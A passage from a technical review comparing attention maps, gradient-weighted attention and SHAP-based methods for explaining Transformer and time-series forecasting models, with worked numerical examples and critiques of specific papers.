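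Edin and colleagues address this with GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), which recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass only, making the weights more equal. For scores of 4, 4 and 0, the weights would change from about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009 to about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The third position, whose value differs, then has enough weight to keep the gradient from vanishing. GIM also treats normalisation factors as constants and halves the gradients of products, as AttnLRP does.

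Self-repair occurred in every input examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. Forecasting models are probably affected too, because neighbouring hours tend to be similar. But the temperature change that corrects for self-repair improved the explanations only slightly. For a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters answering yes-or-no questions, GIM's comprehensiveness was 0.69. It was 0.68 without the temperature change, 0.45 without the halving and 0.36 without the constant normalisation factors. On the same task, AttnLRP, which has no correction for self-repair, scored 0.66 and integrated gradients scored 0.20.

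Edin and colleagues also doubt that one should always correct for self-repair. If two sensors report the same fault, replacing one will not change the alarm, so a small score is right for an engineer who plans to replace only one. An investigator who wants to know what the alarm depended on needs the sensors' joint effect.

### Whether a corrected map still explains with attention

In Barkan and colleagues' experiments, nearly all of the corrected map's improvement over raw attention came from the gradients, so the attention weights may contribute little to such a map. They kept only the top-ranked 30 per cent of the words in each film review, masked the rest and measured how well BERT still classified the reviews. BERT's F1 score was 0.957 with the full text. It was 0.837 when words were ranked by attention alone, 0.946 when they were ranked by positive gradients alone, and 0.949 with Grad-SAM,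 which multiplies the two. On news articles, the score was 0.911 with positive gradients alone and 0.921 with Grad-SAM.

Other results make the weights look more useful. In Liu and colleagues' test, gradient-weighted attention had half as many violations as integrated gradients, which use no attention weights. Gradients with respect to attention weights may be a better signal than gradients with respect to the inputs, which pass through many more operations. This supports looking at the attention layers, but not necessarily relying on the weights that a heat map displays.

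Eggen and colleagues defend keeping attention in an explanation by arguing that a good method should use the mechanisms known to be central to a model, a goal they call "architectural faithfulness". This preference is reasonable, but it is not a decisive argument for attention maps. The values, residual connections and feed-forward networks are also central to a Transformer, and a method such as AttnLRP follows all of them.

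Norm-based scores and rollout still recognisably describe attention. They estimate what information the attention layers moved, and they are the same whichever output is being explained. Gradient-weighted attention and LRP score the inputs for one chosen output, which is what an attribution method does. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of visual explanations, classes Chefer and colleagues' methods as relevance propagation for this reason. They may well be good attribution methods, but they lose the main attraction of a raw map, which is that it shows numbers the model computed and used. If a vendor labels a gradient-weighted map of its sepsis predictor "attention", a hospital should ask which output the gradients refer to and whether the map leaves out negative effects.

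## The case for using SHAP and other attribution methods instead

A gradient-weighted attention map that scores the inputs for one chosen output is already an attribution method, so one could drop the attention weights. Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue for this in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. They point out that in most papers on the attention dispute, the goal is to find out which words mattered most to a prediction. The user is usually a developer, who needs a faithful explanation more than a plausible one. Researchers designed attribution methods for this purpose. These methods typically follow the whole computation from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes only one step.

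Bastings and Filippova also find it odd that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients. If gradients are good enough to be the standard, one might as well use them instead. Convenience isn't much of a reason to prefer attention either, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the model. They also cite evidence that even in translation, where researchers first used attention maps to inspect a model, attribution methods are better at matching words across the two languages.

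This is a strong argument against attention for that goal and that user, but a weaker argument for any particular replacement. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that some attribution methods give unreliable results, even though they are designed to measure importance. They endorse no single method and don't discuss SHAP. Their point about convenience doesn't apply to SHAP, which may need thousands of model runs for one explanation. They also accept that attention could suit other goals, such as helping people finish a task faster.

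The main reasons to choose SHAP are that its values have a sign, are in the units of the output and add up to the difference between the prediction and a base value. SHAP needs some adaptation for time series, which affects the values it gives.

### Adapting SHAP to sequences

Because a long series has far too many cells for exact Shapley values, KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version from Lundberg and Lee, samples some of the possible coalitions, which are sets of inputs that stay present. It runs the model on each coalition with the other inputs replaced, and then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which inputs were present. The coefficients are the estimated SHAP values, provided that the fit gives each coalition $z$ the weight

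$$\pi(z)=\frac{m-1}{\binom{m}{|z|}\,|z|\,(m-|z|)}$$

where $m$ is the number of inputs and $|z|$ is the number present. Coalitions with very few or nearly all of the inputs count most. With 48 inputs, a coalition of one has a weight of 1/48, while a coalition of 24 has a weight of about $2.5\times10^{-15}$ (though there are vastly more of those). The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, so the linear model has to match the real one exactly at both. This is why the values add up correctly even when the individual estimates are poor.

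KernelSHAP doesn't directly suit a recurrent network, because the network carries earlier events in its memory and altering only the newest event would leave them out of the explanation. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) instead alters the whole sequence, replacing absent variables, events or single cells with averages from the training data. The model it explained detected bank account takeovers from a history of logins, transactions and changes to settings.

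The median history had about 139 events, so 32,000 sampled coalitions would cover a negligible share of the possibilities. Bento and colleagues therefore prune the history. They split it into an older and a newer part, treat each part as a single input and compute the two Shapley values exactly, which requires only four coalitions. They move the split back in time until the older part's value is below a chosen tolerance, then keep that part as one input. With a tolerance of 0.025, the median length fell to 14, and they could compute exact values for 58 per cent of the histories instead of 10 per cent. Repeated runs still varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.98 times the mean value, down from 1.71 times without pruning.

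TimeSHAP also revealed a problem with the fraud model. It gave the client's age a notably high attribution, and a later audit found that the model falsely flagged older clients more often. The audit doesn't prove that the attribution was accurate, but it is better evidence than the fraud analysts' confirmation that the highlighted events looked suspicious, which mostly shows that the explanation was plausible.

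Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues (2023), in *WindowSHAP*, object that TimeSHAP assumes the oldest events matter least. That is a little unfair, since TimeSHAP's pruning step checks the value of the older events before merging them. But it checks only their total value, so it could miss two old events with large, opposite effects.

Nayebi and colleagues group neighbouring time steps throughout the series. The simplest of their three algorithms uses windows of equal length. Another slides a window along the series and compares it with everything outside. The third starts with one long window and keeps halving any window whose SHAP value exceeds a threshold. Each hour then gets an equal share of its window's value. For series of 120 hours, merging ten hours at a time reduced computing time by 80 per cent compared with KernelSHAP, but a doctor could no longer tell which of the ten hours mattered.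 The halving algorithm can recover some of this detail, though it would not split a window if the effects inside it cancelled out. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compares eight of the many other ways to divide a series.

Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, go in the opposite direction and score every variable at every time step. They begin with all the cells masked, restore them one at a time in a random order and record the effect of each. They then repeat this in the reverse order and average over several such pairs. What they record is the change in the forecast's squared error:

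$$v(S)=-\big(Y-\hat Y|_S\big)^2$$

Here $Y$ is the value that actually occurred and $\hat Y|_S$ is the forecast when only the cells in $S$ are present. A positive score means that a cell made the forecast more accurate, not that it made the forecast higher. Because the score depends on $Y$, TempShap can explain an error only once the actual value is known. An operator who asks why tomorrow's demand forecast is so high needs a different payoff, such as the forecast itself.

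In a test with artificial data, Zhao and colleagues planted signals in two variables, centred on steps 9 and 17 of a 24-step input. TempShap placed the centres of importance at steps 9.4 and 16.4. GroupSegment-SHAP, which scores groups of variables over segments of time, placed them at 13.0 and 11.5.

Another test used two nearly identical variables, with a correlation of 0.98. Removing one at a time gave the pair only 50 per cent of the value it had when both were removed together, because the remaining variable still supplied almost the same information. TempShap gave the pair 104 per cent. This is a clear advantage over one-at-a-time deletion, but it depends on what counts as an input. When Zhao and colleagues treated each variable's whole history as one input instead of scoring cells, the pair's figure rose to about 347 per cent.

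### How the answer depends on what counts as absent

The electricity example has only three measurements, so one can compute its Shapley values by hand. The attention weights were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the values were 0, 5 and −1. Suppose absent measurements are masked before the softmax, so the remaining weights scale up proportionally to sum to 1, and the output is 0 when no measurements are present.

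| Measurements present | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| First | 0 |
| Second | 5 |
| Third | −1 |
| First and second | 1.11 |
| First and third | −0.125 |
| Second and third | 3.0 |
| All three | 0.9 |

There are six orders in which to add the measurements. In two of them the first measurement comes first and changes nothing. In one it follows the second measurement alone, and the output falls from 5 to 1.11, a change of −3.89. In another it follows the third alone, and the output rises from −1 to −0.125, a change of 0.875. In the remaining two it comes last and lowers the output from 3.0 to 0.9. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes:

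$$\phi_1=\frac{0+0-3.89+0.875-2.1-2.1}{6}\approx-1.20$$

The same procedure gives 2.86 for the second measurement and −0.76 for the third. The three values sum to 0.9, as they should.

One could also keep the attention weights fixed and set only the value of an absent measurement to zero, or to the average of the three values, 4/3. Each choice gives a different result.

| Treatment of an absent measurement | First | Second | Third | Sum |
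|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask it and rescale the other weights | −1.20 | 2.86 | −0.76 | 0.9 |
| Keep the weights, set its value to 0 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Keep the weights, set its value to the average | −0.93 | 0.73 | −0.23 | −0.43 |

All three rows contain correct Shapley values. Masking includes the first measurement's effect of drawing attention away from the others, which fixed weights leave out. Using the average also changes the total, because the values then account for the output being 0.43 below 4/3 instead of 0.9 above zero. The value of the empty set must also be chosen, since a softmax over no measurements has no output. Setting it to 3 instead of 0 would lower each of the three Shapley values in the top row by 1.

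A report of SHAP values, or a comparison of them with attention weights, is incomplete unless it states how absent inputs were treated. In this example, the first measurement has the largest attention weight, but its SHAP value could be strongly negative or exactly zero, depending on that choice.

### A Transformer trained to work with missing inputs

The drawback of masking inputs in an ordinary Transformer is that the model has never had to make predictions without them. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues address this by training the model on incomplete inputs from the start (*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, *Nature Communications*, 2026). Their model, SHAPformer, reads a week of hourly data and forecasts the next week.

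SHAPformer divides its inputs into groups. Past load (electricity demand) forms seven groups, one for each day, and every other variable, such as temperature or the hour of the day, forms its own group. Every group has a 50 per cent chance of being hidden in each training example. To hide a group, SHAPformer sets its attention scores to minus infinity, so the softmax gives it zero weight and increases the other weights to sum to one. This is the treatment of absence in the top row of the table, except that SHAPformer has learned to forecast with groups hidden.

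To explain a forecast, SHAPformer runs on every combination of groups. The German load data and the electricity price data each have 13 groups, which gives 8,192 combinations. The daily scores are Owen values, a variant of Shapley values that first treats the past load as a single variable and then divides its share among the seven days. Hertel and colleagues call the results exact because the method doesn't sample combinations or replacement values. The results are exact for these groups, but they don't measure the contribution of individual hours.

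SHAPformer took 0.60 seconds on a graphics card to explain a load forecast and 0.73 seconds to explain a price forecast. PermutationSHAP, which adds inputs in random orders and replaces absent ones with sampled data, took 484 and 789 seconds on an ordinary Transformer. Much of the gain comes from grouping, since a version of WindowSHAP with the same groups took 3.5 and 5.9 seconds. An artificial dataset had one more variable, which doubled the number of combinations, and required a larger model. On that dataset, SHAPformer took 21.9 seconds and WindowSHAP took 7.8.

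Training on hidden inputs barely affected accuracy. SHAPformer's typical error on the load data was 265.9 megawatts, compared with 263.1 for the ordinary Transformer, and it had the lowest error of all the models on the price data. But it took between 2 and 13 times as long to train as the ordinary Transformer.

Hertel and colleagues used the artificial data to check the explanations. They generated demand from a known formula with daily, weekly and annual patterns, holidays and a multiplier, and also gave the models two irrelevant variables. Then they applied SHAP to the formula itself, resampling absent inputs only in combinations that could occur. This gave a known importance for each variable, as a percentage of the total.

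| Method | Model explained | Average error in importance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPformer | SHAPformer | 1.64 |
| WindowSHAP | Ordinary Transformer | 5.41 |
| PermutationSHAP | Ordinary Transformer | 7.98 |
| Selection weights | Temporal Fusion Transformer | 8.04 |
| KernelSHAP | Ordinary Transformer | 11.09 |

The Temporal Fusion Transformer's selection weights, which its designers meant people to read as variable importance, did not match the known importances. The model produces separate weights for past and future inputs, and neither set matched, nor did any linear combination of the two. The model also gave weight to the irrelevant variables, which is partly unavoidable because softmax weights can get close to zero but never reach it. On the load and price data, the weights also varied by more than 5 percentage points between training runs, compared with less than 2 for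 SHAPformer.

This is some of the most direct evidence against treating a forecaster's built-in weights as measures of importance, but it doesn't clearly favor SHAP in general. PermutationSHAP was hardly more accurate than the selection weights, and KernelSHAP was less accurate. The PermutationSHAP scores may contain some sampling noise, because Hertel and colleagues used only two random orders to compute them, compared with ten when measuring running times. The test also did not evaluate attention weights over time, which are different from the selection weights.

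The standard used for comparison also favours SHAP. The known importances are SHAP values, so a method that measures something else would score badly even if it did so perfectly. They also describe the formula behind the data rather than any trained model. The ordinary Transformer may have learned to use the hour of the day where the formula relies more on past demand, and a faithful explanation of that Transformer would then count as an error.

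Something like this seems to have happened on the real load data. SHAPformer's explanations gave past load the most importance, while those for the ordinary Transformer emphasised the hour and the day of the week. Hertel and colleagues note that a good forecaster could rely on either. They argue that SHAPformer's explanations are true both to the model and to the data, because training with hidden inputs makes it spread its reliance across correlated variables. That is plausible, but it means that part of SHAPformer's advantage comes from being a different model, so it can't be used to explain a forecaster that is already running.

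Some existing models accept incomplete inputs. In *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) use two large forecasters, Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, which others had trained on many kinds of data. Each explanation required withholding seven groups of inputs in all 128 combinations, which took about 5 seconds for Chronos-2 and 367 seconds for TabPFN-TS. The past load received 89 and 87 per cent of the importance, respectively. The groups were coarse, though, and one covered everything more than four weeks old.

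*Unifying Prediction and Explanation in Time-Series Transformers via Shapley-based Pretraining* (Cheng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) avoids the repeated runs by training a Transformer to estimate its own Shapley values. The model, ShapTST, has a second output for these estimates, and training penalises them when they fail to predict how the model's prediction changes as parts of the input are removed. On four datasets, it produced explanations 3.5 to 4.7 times as fast as TimeSHAP, with nearly the same faithfulness scores. But each explanation is itself a prediction, which could be wrong for an unusual patient. ShapTST makes the estimates add up to the correct total by spreading any discrepancy equally over all the cells, so a correct total doesn't show that the individual values are right.

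### Objections to SHAP

Like deletion tests, SHAP can run the model on series that would never occur. In the load data, independent sampling can produce a Monday midnight followed by a Friday noon, or a winter day of 30 °C. The model's output for such a series may be arbitrary, but SHAP includes it in the average like any other output.

SHAP users can draw realistic replacements that fit the inputs still present, or use a model trained to handle missing inputs. But if two sensors always agree and the model reads only one, realistic replacements can give the other credit too, because its reading reveals the first sensor's. A hospital that wants to know what its sepsis predictor uses may prefer unrealistic replacements, while a researcher who wants to learn about sepsis may prefer realistic ones.

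Tests of SHAP are also sensitive to what replaces the deleted values. Zhao and colleagues deleted cells in the order of their TempShap scores and compared the result with an order based on removing one cell at a time. When they replaced deleted cells with the training average, TempShap did better in 26 of 27 runs. When they filled the cells with values estimated from the remaining ones, it did better in only 11. They did not determine why. Until someone explains the reversal, the first result is weak evidence that TempShap found the cells that matter in realistic conditions.

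Correlated time steps also make SHAP values hard to read. If 24 similar hourly readings jointly raise the predicted risk by 0.48, each may get only 0.02, and the chart will look as if nothing much happened. Grouping the readings into a window solves this by giving them a single SHAP value of 0.48. Windows work well if the user knows roughly how long the relevant episodes last, but a window that is too long hides the timing, which may be what the doctor wanted to know.

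A related complaint, from Hill, Hill and colleagues (2025) in *OrdShap*, is that SHAP keeps every input in its original place and so mixes the effect of a reading's value with the effect of its position. A high lactate may matter because it is high or because it came right after admission. In their toy example, hats are worth something only if they come after a bag. With three hats before the bag, the total and every Shapley value are zero, although moving a hat after the bag would change the total. Their method shuffles the events and reports separate scores for value and position. But SHAP's zeros are correct for the order that occurred, since no item contributed anything. Shuffling a medical record could also produce impossible histories, such as a treatment before the test that prompted it.

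Computation time is becoming a less serious objection. PermutationSHAP takes 484 seconds per forecast on the machine that Hertel and colleagues used, so explaining a year of hourly load forecasts would take 49 days. SHAPformer would need less than an hour and a half. But the number of combinations doubles with every additional group, so exact computation is still infeasible for 960 separate cells, and anyone who needs that much detail has to accept sampling error.

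Manipulation is a bigger concern for audits. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers built to discriminate on real data but behave harmlessly on the altered copies that explanation methods create. This is possible because the altered copies look unusual enough for a second model to detect them. The explanations then pointed to innocuous inputs, even though the classifier decided real cases by a characteristic such as race.

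Attention maps can be manipulated too, as in the models whose attention maps hid their use of pronouns, so this objection doesn't favour attention. More realistic replacements would make the altered copies harder to detect. Models that accept masked inputs may be more exposed, because a mask clearly marks an input as incomplete, and a dishonest vendor could train the model to respond differently to it. An auditor who suspects this can compare pairs of real patients who differ mainly in insurance status, which requires no replacements.

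Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) make the most general objection in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to methods that are both complete (the scores add up to the change in the output) and additive, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. They prove that, for models as flexible as neural networks, these scores can be no better than random guessing for some common purposes, such as predicting how the output would respond to a small change in an input.

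A model with one input shows how this can happen. Let $x$ be a rescaled lactate reading, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, and compare

$$f(x)=x\qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x)=3x-2x^2$$

Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual reading, so lactate gets a score of 1 in each. But at the actual reading, $f$ has a slope of 1 and $g$ has a slope of −1. A slightly higher lactate would raise the first model's predicted risk and lower the second's, a difference the score doesn't show.

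The theorems describe what can happen in the worst case, not how often it happens in trained models. The score of 1 still correctly gives the difference between the actual reading and the baseline, and the mistake is to use it to predict the effect of a small change. The theorems don't cover attention weights, but only because those weights don't add up to the change in the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. A doctor who wonders how a slightly higher lactate would change the predicted risk can raise that one reading and run the model again, without using SHAP or an attention map.

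## The case for combining attention maps with SHAP

A Shapley value shows how much a reading changed the predicted risk of sepsis, but not how the model used that reading. An attention map shows part of how the model used it. People who combine the two argue that anyone interpreting a temporal model wants both kinds of information. In *CNN-transformer-based model explained by SHAP and multi-head attention weights*, Stefenon, Matos-Carvalho and colleagues (2026) write that SHAP identifies what contributed most to a forecast, while attention weights show which parts of the time sequence the model weighted most heavily.

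SHAP can score every time step, so it also shows which hours mattered, which weakens the "when" half of this argument. The electricity example makes a better case. The first measurement has an attention weight of 0.7, a value of 0 and, if absent measurements are masked, a Shapley value of −1.20. Someone who saw only the Shapley value would probably conclude that the measurement itself pulled the forecast down. If they also saw the attention weight, they could suspect that the measurement lowered the forecast by taking attention away from the other two. A developer could then investigate why the head attends so heavily to a measurement whose value is 0.

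The three ways to combine attention maps with SHAP are to show both maps side by side, to multiply them into one map, and to build attention into the Shapley computation. These methods differ so much that evidence for one provides little support for the others.

### Showing both maps

The simplest way to combine attention maps with SHAP is to show them side by side. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning*, for instance, uses SHAP to show contributions and attention to indicate the model's focus. The SHAP values keep their signs, units and total, and the reader can see where the two maps differ.

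Differences between the attention map and the SHAP map can help a developer work out how the model used a reading. If a reading has a large SHAP value and a small attention weight, its information may have reached the output through a residual connection or through a neighbouring hour's vector. If it has a large attention weight and a SHAP value near zero, it may be an attention sink, or its effects may cancel out. The developer cannot tell from the two maps alone which explanation is right, but can test each one.

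SHAP values could also help an auditor when an attention map is misleading. Pruthi and colleagues trained a BERT model to rely on pronouns while giving them less than 0.001 per cent of its attention. SHAP values would probably have revealed that reliance, unless the developer had manipulated them too.

The drawback of combining them is that readers have to interpret two charts and can easily mistake the attention map for a ranking of importance. *Effiformer*, a paper on detecting epileptic seizures, uses only SHAP because attention weights have known limits as indicators of importance. That seems sensible for a doctor who only wants to know what triggered the alarm. The attention map is more useful to a developer who can investigate why it differs from the SHAP values.

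### Multiplying attention weights by SHAP values

Stefenon and colleagues go further and merge attention maps and SHAP into a single map, which they call SHAP-MHAW (MHAW stands for multi-head attention weights). They use a single data series, the daily inflow of water at Tucuruí, a hydroelectric dam in Brazil, from January 1998 to July 2023. The model takes the last 15, 30 or 60 days as input and forecasts the same number of days ahead.

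An earlier version of the paper, Stefenon, Matos-Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *CNN-TFT explained by SHAP with multi-head attention weights for time series forecasting*, sets out the procedure. It averages the attention maps until each past day $j$ has one weight $a_j$, computes a SHAP value $\phi_j$ for the same day, and multiplies them:

$$c_j=a_j\,\phi_j$$

A Gaussian filter then smooths the result by replacing each score with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The final map is meant to highlight days that the model both attended to and used.

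In the example Stefenon and colleagues discuss, the ten most recent days account for 85.37 per cent of the total size of the SHAP values. The combined map also peaks near the end of the window, especially in the last six days, which they consider natural for a forecast. They conclude that the product is "a more reliable and interpretable measure of temporal influence than either method alone".

Stefenon and colleagues report no faithfulness test to support combining attention with SHAP. The 85.37 per cent comes from SHAP alone, so it isn't evidence that multiplying by attention improved anything. A map that gives recent days the most weight matches what people expect of rivers, which makes it plausible but not necessarily faithful. The paper's statistical tests all concern forecast accuracy. The model forecasts very well, with an average error of 2.2 per cent over 15 days against 12.4 per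 cent for its best competitor, but an accurate forecast can come with a poor explanation. They also trained the model 50 times to see how much its errors varied, but didn't report whether the combined map stayed the same.

A deletion test would have been fairly easy to run. One could remove days in the order given by attention, by SHAP and by their product, and see which order changes the forecast fastest. The 2025 version says that the map highlights days with a "strong causal influence" on the forecast. The 2026 version rightly drops the word "causal" but keeps the claim about reliability.

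Using a single series also undermines the argument for combining attention with SHAP. With only one variable, each SHAP value already belongs to a particular day, so SHAP shows both what mattered and when. Attention could still add something about the route information takes through the model, but multiplying an attention weight by a SHAP value doesn't show that route.

Smoothing causes a smaller problem. Suppose four consecutive days have scores of 0, 6, −6 and 0, and the filter gives each day a weight of 1/2 and each neighbour 1/4. The smoothed scores are 1.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −1.5. The first and last days had no influence, but they now look as important as the middle two. Stefenon and colleagues say that the influence varies sharply over the last six days, where smoothing would distort it most, though they also plot the unsmoothed product.

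They also disregard the oldest days in the window, where attention and SHAP values are both erratic, and attribute this to the window's edge. But the model may process days near the edge differently, since its convolutions fill in artificial values before the first day. If so, a faithful explanation should show the erratic values.

### What the attention weights refer to in this model

The model has three convolutional layers before its attention layer. Each convolution computes a day's new vector from that day and the three before it. After three layers, the vector for the latest day can contain information from

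$$1+3\times(4-1)=10$$

days. These are the same ten days that account for 85.37 per cent of the SHAP magnitude. A large attention weight on the latest position could therefore reflect any of them, but the product applies all of that weight to the latest day's reading. This is the mixing problem that Jain and Wallace suspected in their recurrent models, though here it has a known limit of ten days.

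The model also has a path around the attention layer. It joins the output of the convolutions to the output of the attention layer, averages both over all days and applies one linear layer. If $h_i$ is the convolutional vector for day $i$, $o_i$ the attention output for that day and $w$ the number of days, the forecast is

$$\hat y=W_1\,\frac1w\sum_i h_i+W_2\,\frac1w\sum_i o_i+b$$

The first term doesn't involve the attention weights. A day could strongly affect the forecast through that term while receiving almost no attention, and the product would understate its effect. Suppose yesterday's inflow raises the forecast by 100 cubic metres per second, entirely through the convolutions, and has an attention weight of 0.01. An older day raises the forecast by 20 and has a weight of 0.10. Their products are 1 and 2, so the older day looks twice as important even though its effect is a fifth as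 large.

Averaging the attention maps over days is a better choice than it might seem. For a single head with values $v_j$, the average in the second term is

$$\frac1w\sum_i\sum_j A_{ij}v_j=\sum_j a_j v_j,\qquad a_j=\frac1w\sum_i A_{ij}$$

so $a_j$ is the exact weight with which the value for day $j$ enters the average. This no longer holds once one also averages over the model's four heads, because they don't share their values as the heads of the Temporal Fusion Transformer do.

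How much these gaps matter depends on how much each term contributes to the forecast, which Stefenon and colleagues don't report. They could find out by retraining the model with equal attention weights, the test that Wiegreffe and Pinter used on text classifiers. If the accuracy barely changed, there would be little reason to include attention in the explanation.

### The product on three measurements

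In the electricity example, one can check the combined map by hand.

| Measurement | Attention weight | Shapley value (masked) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | −1.20 | −0.84 |
| Second | 0.2 | 2.86 | 0.57 |
| Third | 0.1 | −0.76 | −0.08 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.35 |

The products sum to −0.35 instead of 0.9, which would mean that the measurements together lowered the output, when in fact they raised it. Rescaling can't fix this, because making the products sum to 0.9 would require multiplying them by about −2.6, which would reverse every sign.

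The product also ranks the first measurement above the second, which supplied nearly all of the output. It reaches this ranking by counting attention twice. The masked Shapley values already include the effect of each weight, because masking a measurement removes its weight and redistributes it to the others. The ranking itself could still be defended, because removing the first measurement changes the output by 2.1, while removing the second changes it by about 1.0.

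The double counting is easiest to see with fixed attention weights and absent values set to zero. A measurement's Shapley value is then its weight times its value, $\alpha_i v_i$, and the combined score is

$$\alpha_i\cdot\alpha_i v_i=\alpha_i^2\,v_i$$

If two measurements have weights of 0.6 and 0.3 and values of 5 and 10, each contributes 3.0 to the output. But their combined scores are 1.8 and 0.9, so the map shows the first as twice as important as the second.

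Multiplying SHAP values by attention weights is harmless in some cases. If all inputs have the same attention weight, the products are the SHAP values on a smaller scale. If inputs with larger absolute SHAP values always have larger weights, the ranking stays the same, although the relative gaps between scores grow. Because attention weights are positive, multiplication never changes the sign of an individual score. But in all these cases, the SHAP values alone would have given the reader the same information.

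In an audit, multiplying SHAP values by attention weights could hide a token's influence on the prediction. If a model gives a pronoun an attention weight of 0.00001, the product is tiny even when the pronoun's SHAP value is very large. Side-by-side maps would show the discrepancy.

### Multiplication as a filter

A defender of multiplying attention scores by SHAP scores could say that the product is meant as a filter, not as a way to divide the output among the inputs. It keeps an input only if both methods mark it as important, which should remove false alarms if the two methods make different mistakes.

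Francis and Darr (2025), in *Interpretable AI for Time-Series*, combine attention maps with Grad-CAM maps, which use gradients to show which stretches of the input supported a prediction. They train a convolutional network and a Transformer on the same series, then multiply the Grad-CAM map from the first by the attention map from the second. They argue that this suppresses activations that appear in only one map and amplifies those that appear in both. They don't use SHAP, which they consider faithful but too slow for real-time use.

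They also state that multiplying the two maps gives a smaller expected error than placing them side by side, if the noise in the maps is Gaussian. This can't be true in general. Suppose both maps are perfect and two time steps have true importances of 0.5 and 0.1. Multiplying the maps gives 0.25 and 0.01, which turns a fivefold difference into a 25-fold one. Placing the maps side by side would have introduced no error.

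Unlike Stefenon and colleagues, Francis and Darr report a deletion test, using recordings of heartbeats. Masking the 20 per cent of each recording that the merged map ranked highest reduced accuracy by 41.3 per cent, against 28.5 per cent for the convolutional network. This is some evidence that the merged map finds important stretches. However, they don't give results for the attention map alone or for random masking, so it isn't clear how much the merging helped. The two figures also seem to come from different models, and a model that is more sensitive to damaged input would show a larger drop with the same map.

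It is also uncertain whether this test supports multiplication. Francis and Darr describe merging the maps by multiplication in one place, and by a weighted average and a small trained network in another. They say they prefer the trained network because it improved faithfulness by 12 per cent over fixed weights. Since the two maps come from separate networks, a stretch that only the Transformer relied on could also disappear from the merged map.

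### Building attention into the Shapley computation

Attention can also be used to compute the Shapley values. SHAPformer, the forecasting model from Hertel and colleagues, hides inputs by blocking attention to them. To hide Tuesday's electricity demand, for example, it has to block the other positions' attention to Tuesday in every layer that processes past data, and again when the forecast uses the output of those layers, because the residual path still carries Tuesday's own vector through the network.

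SHAPformer avoids the double counting in the product because it measures how the forecast changes when it blocks an input, and does not use the size of an attention weight to measure importance.

Blocking a past day hides its temperature and calendar information as well as its demand, because the day's vectors contain all three. Hertel and colleagues assume that this has a negligible effect, since the model uses the other variables mainly as context for that day's demand. That is plausible, but some of the importance attributed to Tuesday's demand may be due to Tuesday's weather.

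On artificial data with known Shapley values, SHAPformer was also accurate for individual forecasts. Hertel and colleagues report an average error of 0.016 per score, compared with 0.049 for WindowSHAP and 0.063 for KernelSHAP on an ordinary Transformer, though the methods again explained different models.

Eggen and colleagues use attention in almost the opposite way. They average Grad-SAM's products of attention weights and positive gradients into one table $M$, then define a game in which the players are the words of a text and the value of a coalition is a sum of entries in $M$. They never remove an input from the model, so they need only one run and one backward pass, whereas SHAP needs many runs.

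They try three games. In the simplest, a coalition is worth the sum of the entries for the classification token, the special token whose vector feeds the prediction:

$$v(S)=\sum_{i\in S}M_{\text{CLS},i}$$

Adding word $i$ adds $M_{\text{CLS},i}$ whichever words are already there, so its Shapley value, the average over all orders, is that same number. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that the result is only a scaled version of the gradient-weighted attention. If the head in the electricity example fed the prediction directly, the three measurements would get 0, 1.0 and 0. These scores are much closer to what the head computed than the product was, but the method has the same gaps as other gradient-weighted maps.

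In the second game, a coalition of two or more words is worth the sum of the entries between its members, and a single word is worth its entry for itself. For a text of $N$ words, the formula that Eggen and colleagues derive simplifies to

$$\phi_i=\frac12\sum_{j\ne i}(M_{ij}+M_{ji})+\frac{M_{ii}}{N}-\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{j\neq i}M_{jj}$$

The Shapley computation splits each pair's total equally between the two words, with a small adjustment for the attention from each word to itself. So it again does little more than add up entries of the table.

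The third game counts only the larger of $M_{ij}$ and $M_{ji}$ for each pair. The larger entry is the same in every coalition, so the formula above still works with that entry in place of the sum. Eggen and colleagues, however, say that this game rules out a similar shortcut, so they computed the scores exactly only for sentences of up to 15 tokens and otherwise sampled 100 coalitions. Sampling hurt the results on long film reviews, where the randomly sampled version had a comprehensiveness of 0.059, barely above the 0.039 of random scores.

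Eggen and colleagues tested their methods on BERT models that classify text. The table shows comprehensiveness, for which higher is better.

| Method | Short sentences | Sentences | Film reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.074 | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Raw attention, classification token | 0.132 | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.169 | 0.152 | 0.115 | 0.086 |
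| Second game (pairs of words) | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.125 | 0.102 |
| First game (classification token) | 0.209 | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.216 | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

The first game clearly outperformed raw attention and roughly matched SHAP on the two sets of sentences. On film reviews it outperformed SHAP, although SHAP had better sufficiency, at 0.179 against 0.208 (lower is better). SHAP also preserved the model's decisions better when only the top 20 per cent of tokens remained, with an F1 of 0.859 against 0.812. On news articles SHAP did better on all three measures.

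These are good results for a method that needs so little computation, but they aren't evidence for combining attention with Shapley values, because the best of the three games is the one in which the Shapley formula has no effect. Grad-SAM scores each token by averaging that token's own row of the table, while the first game uses the row for the classification token. This choice of row seems to explain the whole improvement. A forecasting model might have no classification token, and Eggen and colleagues did not test their games on time series.

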